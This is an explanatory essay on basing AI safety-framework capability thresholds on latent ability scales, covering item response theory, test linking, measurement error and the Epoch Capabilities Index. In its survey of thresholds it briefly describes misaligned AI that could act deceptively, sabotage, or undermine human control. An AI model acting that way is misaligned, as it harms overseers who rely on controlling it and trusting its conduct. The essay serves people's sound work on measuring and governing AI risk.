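# Latent ability scales as a basis for AI capability thresholds

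## What are capability thresholds, and what scale do they lack?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has promised to reassess a model or strengthen its safeguards. Developers make these promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link what their models can do to the protections those models need. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of at least twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks deal with rare and very large harms, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that undermine human control or take over the work of AI research.

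AI developers define their capability thresholds in words. For example, a model crosses one if it could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. Tests provide evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold, but no test score defines the threshold, and models soon become too capable for the tests to measure. Schools have a similar problem, because exam papers change every year and examiners have to compare students who sat different ones. Psychometrics, the statistics of measuring ability from test answers, handles this by treating ability as latent, which means it can't be observed directly. Statisticians infer it from performance on many questions and place people and questions on one scale. Could AI developers set their thresholds on such a scale?

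### From a threat to a safeguard

For biological weapons, for example, a developer begins with a threat scenario, in which specialists work out how an attack might happen and what currently prevents it. They might conclude that most would-be attackers fail because they lack laboratory skill. The developer then defines a capability that would remove this obstacle, tests whether a model has it, and judges the results. If the model has the capability, or the results are too close to tell, the developer adds safeguards.

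Most of the difficulty lies in testing and judging. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three kinds of assessment. The cheapest compares a new model with an older one on the same biology tests. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model already judged safe to release, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise, the developer can look for the specific obstacle, in this case by checking whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. The most expensive is a simulation in which novices attempt a stand-in for the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate.

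The quick comparison depends on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Each question or task is called an item. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Benchmarks become less informative in two main ways. One is saturation, when models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. The other is contamination, when a model has been exposed to the items or their answers before the test, often in its training data, so a high score may reflect memory.

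People make the final decision. At Anthropic, subject experts write up the evidence, and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides what it means for the company's risk assessment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. These range from filters that block dangerous requests to tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

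### The thresholds in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) contains four thresholds. Two of them, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in reports on its models, concern chemical and biological weapons.

CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

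CB-2 covers novel weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, this team could design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, whereas with only the AI of 2023 it would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

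The third threshold concerns misaligned AI, systems that might pursue aims their operators do not share. It applies once people rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act independently and deceptively, so that they could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage.

The fourth threshold concerns automated research, for now only research on AI itself. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if it finds either of two things. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration, in which aggregate AI capabilities advance at twice both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed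 much to the work. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, in a way that would probably lead to still more acceleration.

"Double" here means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at the old rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, which together make a ninefold advance. Two such years make 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double speed means an 81-fold advance, not the 18-fold advance that doubling the multiple would give. Doubling the speed doubles the logarithm of the advance (log 81 is twice log 9). But computing power and efficiency are inputs, and the threshold is about capabilities. Finding that capabilities have advanced twice as fast requires a scale on which to measure them. Anthropic has used an internal index as part of its evidence.

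Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale". The level for cyberattacks is similar, and an exploratory level covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Two more levels concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the higher one if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. In April the company also added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels. This tier covers harms that are significant but not severe, and models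 with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company cannot rule out them undermining human control.

The second version of OpenAI's framework, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), defines two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, gives an example of a decision under the framework. Based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra.

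### The price of stating thresholds in words

All of these thresholds describe outcomes in the world, which is reasonable because outcomes are what people care about. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. The company dropped this approach in October 2024, explaining that such tests may miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it still cannot give much advance detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

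The wording has not been stable, though. Until May 2026 the CB-2 threshold asked whether a model could "significantly help" certain threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests, acknowledged that on a very literal reading many models already did so, simply by making such people more productive. Anthropic reworded the threshold the following month. The automated research threshold went through three wordings in five months. The February version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, so in April, as Anthropic (2026) explained, the company specified progress. In July it addressed the case where AI tools speed research up dramatically but other factors slow it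 down, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, and remarked that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A collection of test results also can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold that has no number. In a trial of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, specialists worked with the model on a biological scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The question is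 fair, because nobody has published such a number.

There was less agreement about automated research. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold, citing how much AI was already speeding up the company's work. Some of this disagreement is about facts that no scale would settle, such as how much of the speed-up is due to AI, but some comes from the lack of a shared measure of progress.

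### Compute and risk have units

A developer or a government could set a threshold on capability or on something else. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability with several alternatives.

A compute threshold applies to any model whose training used more than a stated amount of computation. Training compute is easy to measure and has generally risen with capability. But better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, and some large models have only benign abilities. The Forum therefore recommends compute as a first filter at best. A risk threshold limits expected harm itself, stated as a probability and a severity. Aviation regulators set this kind of limit when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they can draw on long records and well-understood kinds of failure. AI has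 no such record, and it may fail in ways nobody has seen. Under an outcome-based threshold, the developer names an intolerable outcome and asks whether its model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it.

Capability thresholds are the most common type. The Forum regards them as an effective compromise because capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and easier to assess than risk. That seems right, but capability, as the frameworks now use it, has no unit, whereas compute is measured in operations and risk in probabilities.

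### What a common scale could add

The most immediate benefit of a latent scale would be letting developers compare models that were never given the same test, provided that other models or tests connect them. At present, they can compare two models directly only if both were given the same tests under similar conditions, and fewer models have tests in common as tests saturate and drop out of use.

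A scale would also quantify uncertainty. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty", which could mean anything from slight doubt to nearly even odds. An estimate of latent ability comes with a margin of error, which a reader can compare with the estimate's distance from the threshold.

Developers have wanted to measure how far a model is from a dangerous capability, but have not managed to. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer between its tests and the real danger, equal to a sixfold scaling-up of the model. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, and it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Google DeepMind still keeps a "safety buffer". It sets alert thresholds to warn when a model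 may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may adjust them if progress speeds up. The thresholds can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information, and Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

A scale that measures distances lets developers track trends, which gives them early warning. If successive models climb the scale at a known pace, a developer can estimate when one will reach a given point and start building the safeguards, which may take longer to prepare than the model.

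All this depends on the scale being a good one. Four conditions matter most:

1. The scale has to measure one dimension, or a few known ones. A single number describes a model well only if its abilities rise and fall together. If one model excels at virology and another at programming, giving both the same score hides the difference that a weapons threshold is about.
2. Its meaning has to stay stable over time. A threshold written in 2026 has to pick out the same ability in 2028, when developers may have replaced every test and the models may work differently.
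3. Its units have to suit their use. To say that one model is above a line and another below it, a scale needs only the right order. To say that progress has doubled, it needs equal steps: ten points gained near the top must stand for as much as ten points gained lower down.
4. Points on the scale have to correspond to real harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 illustrates the difficulty. The model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, yet it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

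## How does item response theory measure ability?

AI developers usually report a benchmark result as accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. But accuracy depends on the items as well as on the model. Suppose two models score 90% and 98.5% on an easy test, and 27% and 73% on a hard one. The gap between them is 8.5 percentage points on the easy test and 46 on the hard one, though neither model has changed.

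The choice of items can also change how a real model compares with others. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, V4 was about level with leading American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which it had committed to in advance, V4 was closer to a model released eight months earlier. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, that using an average also means assuming every item is equally informative.

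Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separate a test taker's ability from the difficulty of each test item. The chance of a right answer depends on both. Statisticians developed IRT for people sitting exams, but the same mathematics works for AI models. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), for example, the test taker is a language model, and the response is the score for its answer to a benchmark question.

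### The Rasch model

The simplest version takes its name from Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician who published it in 1960:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a test taker answers an item correctly, θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. P depends only on the difference between θ and b. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when θ is one unit above b, 88% when θ is two units above, and 27% when θ is one unit below.

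The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 90% chance is odds of 9. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on any item. If we divide one test taker's odds on an item by another's, the item's difficulty cancels out. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. In the example above, the stronger model's odds are about 7.3 times the weaker model's on both the easy test and the hard one. The 8.5-point gap and the 46-point gap therefore represent the same difference in ability, about two units.

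For an AI model, a 73% chance of success makes more sense as the share of items of that difficulty that the model would get right. It can't always mean success on 73 out of 100 attempts at one item, because a model can run on settings that make it give the same answer every time.

Truong and Koyejo (2025) prove in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, that under the Rasch model the total number of right answers contains all the information the test provides about ability, regardless of which items were answered correctly. If every AI model takes the same complete test, the Rasch model therefore ranks them exactly as average accuracy does. It changes the spacing between them and supplies margins of error, but it is most useful when AI models take different tests.

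### Discrimination and guessing

In the Rasch model, the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability for every item. The two-parameter model drops this restriction:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new symbol, a, is the item's discrimination. If a is 2, a test taker whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one whose ability is one unit below succeeds 12%. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item separates the two only weakly. The total number of right answers no longer contains all the information about ability, so the ability estimate weights each right answer by the item's discrimination. A right answer on an item with a = 2 counts four times as much as one on an item with a = 0.5.

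Multiple-choice tests have a further complication, since even a hopeless test taker will sometimes guess correctly. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, the guessing floor c is around 0.25. A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty then has about a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, halfway between the floor and 100%. Difficulty is usually the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, but guessing raises that chance here.

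Studying individual items can also expose faulty ones. If weak models do as well on an item as strong models, something may be wrong with the question or its answer key. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check on GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. About 8.8% of the benchmark's items had faults, including one where the grading accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". After researchers removed the faulty items, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among eleven models.

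Psychometricians disagree about whether discrimination should vary. Rasch's followers argue that items with different discriminations do not measure quite the same thing, and they discard items that don't fit the Rasch model. Others reply that real items do differ and that discarding them wastes information. Truong and Koyejo recommend the Rasch model where it fits well enough, and CAISI uses it because it is simple and predicts results well. The Rasch model is also attractive for capability thresholds because evaluators can add other AI models to the data without changing the order of two that took the same items. When discriminations are estimated, the new data may change the items' weights and so the order.

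### Estimating everything at once

Evaluators start with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each item, where 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one. They don't yet know the models' abilities or the items' difficulties. A computer searches for the values that make the results in the table most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

To fit the Rasch model, a computer can start by setting every ability and difficulty estimate to zero, which makes every predicted chance of a right answer 50%. If an AI model got 70 of 100 items right instead of the predicted 50, the computer raises its estimate of that model's ability. If fewer models solved an item than predicted, it raises its estimate of the item's difficulty. It then recalculates the predictions and adjusts again, until the predicted number of right answers matches the actual number for each model and each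 item.

This procedure fails for a model with a perfect score, because no finite ability predicts a score of 100%. Evaluators can avoid this by assuming at the start that abilities are likely to fall within a certain range. Estimating abilities and difficulties together also biases the difficulties on short tests, though Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small in practice on tests with more than about 100 items. Benchmarks usually have plenty of items but far fewer test takers than school exams, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ask in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* whether the standard methods still work under those conditions.

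Even unlimited data can't determine where zero is on the ability scale. If we add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, so the predicted probabilities do too. In the two-parameter model, the size of the unit is also arbitrary, because we can double all the abilities and difficulties and halve all the discriminations without changing any prediction. Evaluators have to set the zero and the unit by convention. For the zero, they might set the average ability or one item's difficulty to 0. For the unit, they might set one item's discrimination or the standard deviation of the abilities to 1.

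These choices don't distort comparisons between models within one analysis, but they can change what a threshold means. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 4 on a scale whose zero is the average ability of the models tested. When evaluators add stronger models to the data, the average rises, and 4 stands for a higher ability than it did when the developer set the threshold. A lasting threshold needs an origin that doesn't move, such as one defined by a fixed set of items.

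The unit of an ability scale is a convention, as CAISI's scale shows. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, a 200-point increase tripled the odds of solving a task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 400 points as a tenfold increase in the odds, which is almost the same unit, since tripling twice gives a ninefold increase. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by the same factor, but it is harder to say whether they are equal steps in ability.

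### How precise is an estimate?

An item tells evaluators most about a model when they can't predict the result. If a model is almost certain to succeed, watching it succeed adds very little. IRT expresses this with the information function, which for one item in the two-parameter model is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50%. The information from separate items adds up. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an ability estimate, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The following table shows the result for a test of 100 items that all have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1.

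| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information per item | Standard error with 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.75 |

A set of 100 items measures a model's ability almost four times as precisely when that ability matches the items' difficulty as when it is four units higher. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, because a score near 100% looks as exact as any other.

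An item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, so doubling the discrimination quadruples the information when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. But when difficulty and ability are two units apart, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides less information than one with a discrimination of 1, because the model's result on the more discriminating item is already close to certain.

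Test designers exploit this by choosing items to suit the test taker. In an adaptive test, a computer updates the ability estimate after each answer and then picks the most informative item to ask next. The GRE, an American exam for graduate school, has used this method for years. Truong and colleagues report that adaptive selection needed about 31 of the 4,985 items in AIR-Bench, an AI safety benchmark, to reach 95% reliability. This means that real differences in ability accounted for 95% of the variation in the estimates. Fifty items chosen at random were not enough to reach that level. A developer that cared only about one threshold could collect items with difficulties close to it, where precision matters most.

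Margins of error also show which comparisons deserve little weight. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's ability at 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini's at 749 ± 46, both with 95% intervals. The intervals overlap, so V4's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is uncertain, but the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Because abilities and difficulties share a scale, evaluators can compare AI models that never took the same test. Psychometricians call this linking. A simple example, with a discrimination of 1 throughout, needs only two tests and two models. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that all the items within a test are equally difficult. The Rasch formula then rearranges to

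θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P))

where ln is the natural logarithm, and P is now the model's score on the test.

1. The old test has a difficulty of 0, which fixes the origin. Model Y scores 90% on it. The odds are 9, and ln 9 is 2.2, so Y's ability is 2.2.
2. Model Y also takes a new test and scores 27%. The logarithm of those odds is −1.0, which puts Y one unit below the new test's difficulty. The difficulty must therefore be 3.2.
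3. Model Z takes only the new test and scores 73%. That puts Z one unit above the test's difficulty, so Z's ability is 4.2.

Z now has a place on the old test's scale without having taken the old test. The formula predicts that Z would have scored about 98.5% on it. At scores that high, the old test would be nearly useless for measuring further progress, but it would still set the scale's origin.

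Linking the tests adds error. Suppose each test has 100 items. Y's ability has a standard error of 0.33, because the old test was rather easy for Y. The estimate of the new test's difficulty carries that error plus some of its own, and both carry over to the estimate of Z's ability, which has a standard error of 0.46. The gap between Y and Z is more certain, with a standard error of 0.32, because both took the new test. If Y's score on the old test was too high by luck, Y and Z are both placed too high on the scale by the same amount. This shared error doesn't affect which model ranks higher, but it can affect whether Z appears to have passed a fixed point on the scale.

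Evaluators can reduce the error by having many models take both tests. CAISI keeps older benchmarks in its calculation for this reason. Its chart of cyber abilities uses Cybench and CVE-Bench as well as newer tests, which helps to place older and newer models on the same scale. Most AI models have never taken most benchmarks, but the calculation can leave out the missing results. CAISI also uses IRT to estimate missing results. It ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of its 285 security challenges and estimated from those results that V4 would solve 32% of the full set.

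This procedure works only if the new test relates to ability in the same way for Y and Z. If Z had seen the questions in training, or if the two models approached the tasks very differently, the calculation would still give 4.2, but that estimate would be wrong.

### What the models assume

The formulas above use a single θ for each test taker, which assumes that all the items test the same ability. Psychometricians call this assumption unidimensionality. When it is false, the Rasch model can give two AI models with different strengths the same ability and predict neither one's results well. Researchers can test the assumption with factor analysis, which looks for patterns in how scores vary together, and can replace θ with several abilities if one isn't enough. CAISI uses the simpler method of fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 was similar to a model released in December 2025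 on the overall scale and to one released in February 2026 on the cyber scale.

The other main assumption is local independence, which means that once we know a test taker's ability and the items' difficulties, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. The computer relies on this when it multiplies the probabilities of separate answers to find the probability of the whole table. Ten questions about one passage break the assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. The ability estimate may still be sound, but its margin of error will be too narrow. In the extreme case, 100 items that come in ten groups, each passed or failed as a whole, carry only as much information as ten items. For a model whose ability matches the items' difficulty, the true standard error is then 0.63, but the formula gives 0.20.

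IRT treats whatever ability and difficulty don't explain as random noise. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically break this assumption. AI models' answers depend on the wording of a question, the answer format and the settings the models run on, and these can affect many items in the same direction. Benchmarks usually include only one wording of each question, often written by the same team.

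Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight kinds of task, using both the original questions and reworded versions. A model's accuracy on the original wording differed from its average over the reworded versions by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied with the model and the task. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger Qwen model on the original wording but lost to it on the reworded versions. Accuracy shifted less for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, by up to about 8 points on one task. The problem may therefore shrink as models improve, but these were preliminary tests on a couple of benchmarks, and a shift of a few points can matter near a threshold.

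### What does a report of "capability" mean?

Jo and Wilson's main argument is that anyone who reports a model's capability relies on a theory of what capability is, whether or not they state it. Reporting average accuracy implies classical test theory, in which a score is a true score plus random error. Item response theory (IRT) defines capability as a position on a latent scale. The two theories can give different results for the same answers, so two models with equal accuracy can have different abilities under IRT.

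Suppose a test has 50 items with a discrimination of 2 and 50 with a discrimination of 0.5, all with a difficulty of 0. One AI model gets 40 of the high-discrimination items and 20 of the others right. A second gets 20 of the high-discrimination items and 40 of the others right. Both score 60%, but the two-parameter IRT model gives the first an ability of 0.57 and the second an ability of −0.05. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it would look like a real gap. The Rasch model would give both the same ability, so the term "IRT ability" is not specific enough to settle which AI model did better.

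In Jo and Wilson's experiment, accuracy and IRT ranked the models in mostly the same order, but equal accuracy on two tasks could correspond to different abilities. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at judging whether any word in a list belonged to a category, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier. Jo and Wilson also tried two statistical models that estimate separate skills. One produced much higher scores for social reasoning than the other because it could attribute poor film recommendations to weak world knowledge rather than weak social reasoning.

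Jo and Wilson therefore want evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" with their results. Evaluators would use the card to explain what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to underlying skills, and which influences, such as wording or settings, they varied or held constant. They would also check whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory.

Jo and Wilson accept that the final test of a score is whether it predicts what happens in the real world, but they think unclear measures can hide failures and inflate confidence. This is their reply to the objection that a score only needs to predict well, and it is stronger for capability thresholds than for most uses of benchmarks. A company can check whether a score predicts customer satisfaction, but not whether it predicts biological attacks, which the company hopes will never happen. For thresholds, it therefore depends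 more on knowing what the score measures.

The US standards agency NIST, of which CAISI is part, gives similar advice. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the benchmark could have contained different questions. A difference between two AI models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. A safety framework needs the generalized figure because the risks it addresses are not limited to the benchmark questions.

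To estimate it, Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which are already widely used in other fields. These models are closely related to the Rasch model. They estimate an ability for each AI model and treat the difficulties of the questions as random draws from a larger population. In tests with 22 leading models and three benchmarks, they gave similar accuracy estimates to simple averaging, with narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, advises evaluators to say which kind of accuracy they mean, choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. It doesn't prescribe one formula for every evaluation.

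The writers of GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, labelled each question by how hard it should be for people. These labels were only weakly related to the difficulties that NIST estimated from AI models' answers. The labels may be inaccurate, or people and AI models may find different questions hard. Either way, an item's place on an AI ability scale doesn't show how much human expertise the item demands, and many thresholds in safety frameworks concern that expertise.

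## How are benchmarks combined into one capability index?

Item response theory (IRT) works from a table of right and wrong answers, but for many benchmarks only the overall scores are public. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines these scores into a single capability index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). Three of its five authors work at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research.

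### One equation for all benchmarks

The method rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the two-parameter IRT model applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. C is an AI model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. The function σ (sigma) is the same S-shaped curve as before, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

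The slope depends largely on how much a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a slightly better model can go from failing most of them to passing most, so the slope is steep. If they range from easy to very hard, the score rises slowly as capability increases.

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would hold. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up. The other results came from outside sources, which did not always test every model in the same way. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models would do little to link the benchmarks. They also left out systems built to excel at one benchmark, and they started their main analysis in 2023 because earlier results are sparse.

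To fit the equation, a computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. As in IRT, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

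### What whole-benchmark scores hide

MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, enters the calculation as one number per model, and a much shorter benchmark counts just as much. Splitting MMLU into two halves of similar difficulty would double its influence without changing any model's answers. Total scores also don't reveal faulty questions, such as those researchers found in GSM8K, and they are identical for two models that solve different halves of a benchmark.

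A total score can also misrepresent how far apart models are in ability. Suppose half of a benchmark's items have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 6, all with a discrimination of 1. A model that improves from −2 to 1 gains 31 percentage points, mostly on the easy items. The larger improvement from 1 to 5 adds only 26 points, because no items have difficulties in that range. With answers to individual items, IRT would estimate the difficulties of the two groups separately. The whole-benchmark equation has only one difficulty and one slope, so it would fit a single smooth curve to both groups and give inaccurate estimates for models in between.

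Ho and colleagues accepted these losses because overall scores let them include more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier uses of IRT on language models. They would like to apply the method to individual answers once enough are available.

### How well does the equation fit?

The equation explains on average 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

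The rate of progress doesn't depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The researchers refitted the equation 100 times, each time dropping some of the benchmarks at random. The median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% also fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did.

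The estimates are least reliable at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the scores are near zero, on the flat bottom of the S-curve, and provide little information about how hard each benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. This matters for capability thresholds because a developer would want to set one above the ability of current models, where only the hardest benchmarks can mark its position.

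### Forecasts and better algorithms

The equation doesn't include dates or training compute, so nothing in it forces capability to rise steadily. Yet the best models at each date lie close to a straight line, which climbs 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Extending the line three years gives a capability of around 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive. They tested the approach by fitting a line to only the data available in September 2024. That line slightly underestimated capability over the following year, when reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived.

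The same scale can help to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. Ho and colleagues write

C = k log F + b

where F is the compute used in training, k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms.

1. They estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, give an average k of 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 units.
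2. With k known, they work out b for each leading model and find that it rises by about 0.297 a year.
3. A developer can trade that gain for compute. Each year it needs exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six times, less compute to reach the same capability.

The figure of six is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of 20. With their margins of error, the estimates range from 1 to 50. Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which algorithms become three times as efficient, falls well within that range.

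### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and adds older ones to cover lower levels of ability. Each must be scored from 0 to 1, which rules out leaderboards based on head-to-head votes. Some results come from developers, who may publish only flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that report every result.

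For readability, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI, which fixes the scale's zero and unit. The two models are 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' results, so one of those units equals about 24 ECI points.

The upper anchor has changed slightly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting for reasoning length. By the end of 2025, in Epoch's data, 150 was the score for GPT-5 at its high setting. Epoch has since replaced separate scores for each setting with one score per model, based on that model's strongest results, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*. If a stronger version of GPT-5 is assigned 150, every other score above 130 falls a little. A threshold written as an ECI score would therefore also have to specify the version of the index.

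The effect of a one-point ECI increase on a model's expected score also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so near that difficulty one ECI point raises the expected score more on ARC-AGI.

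| ECI score | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
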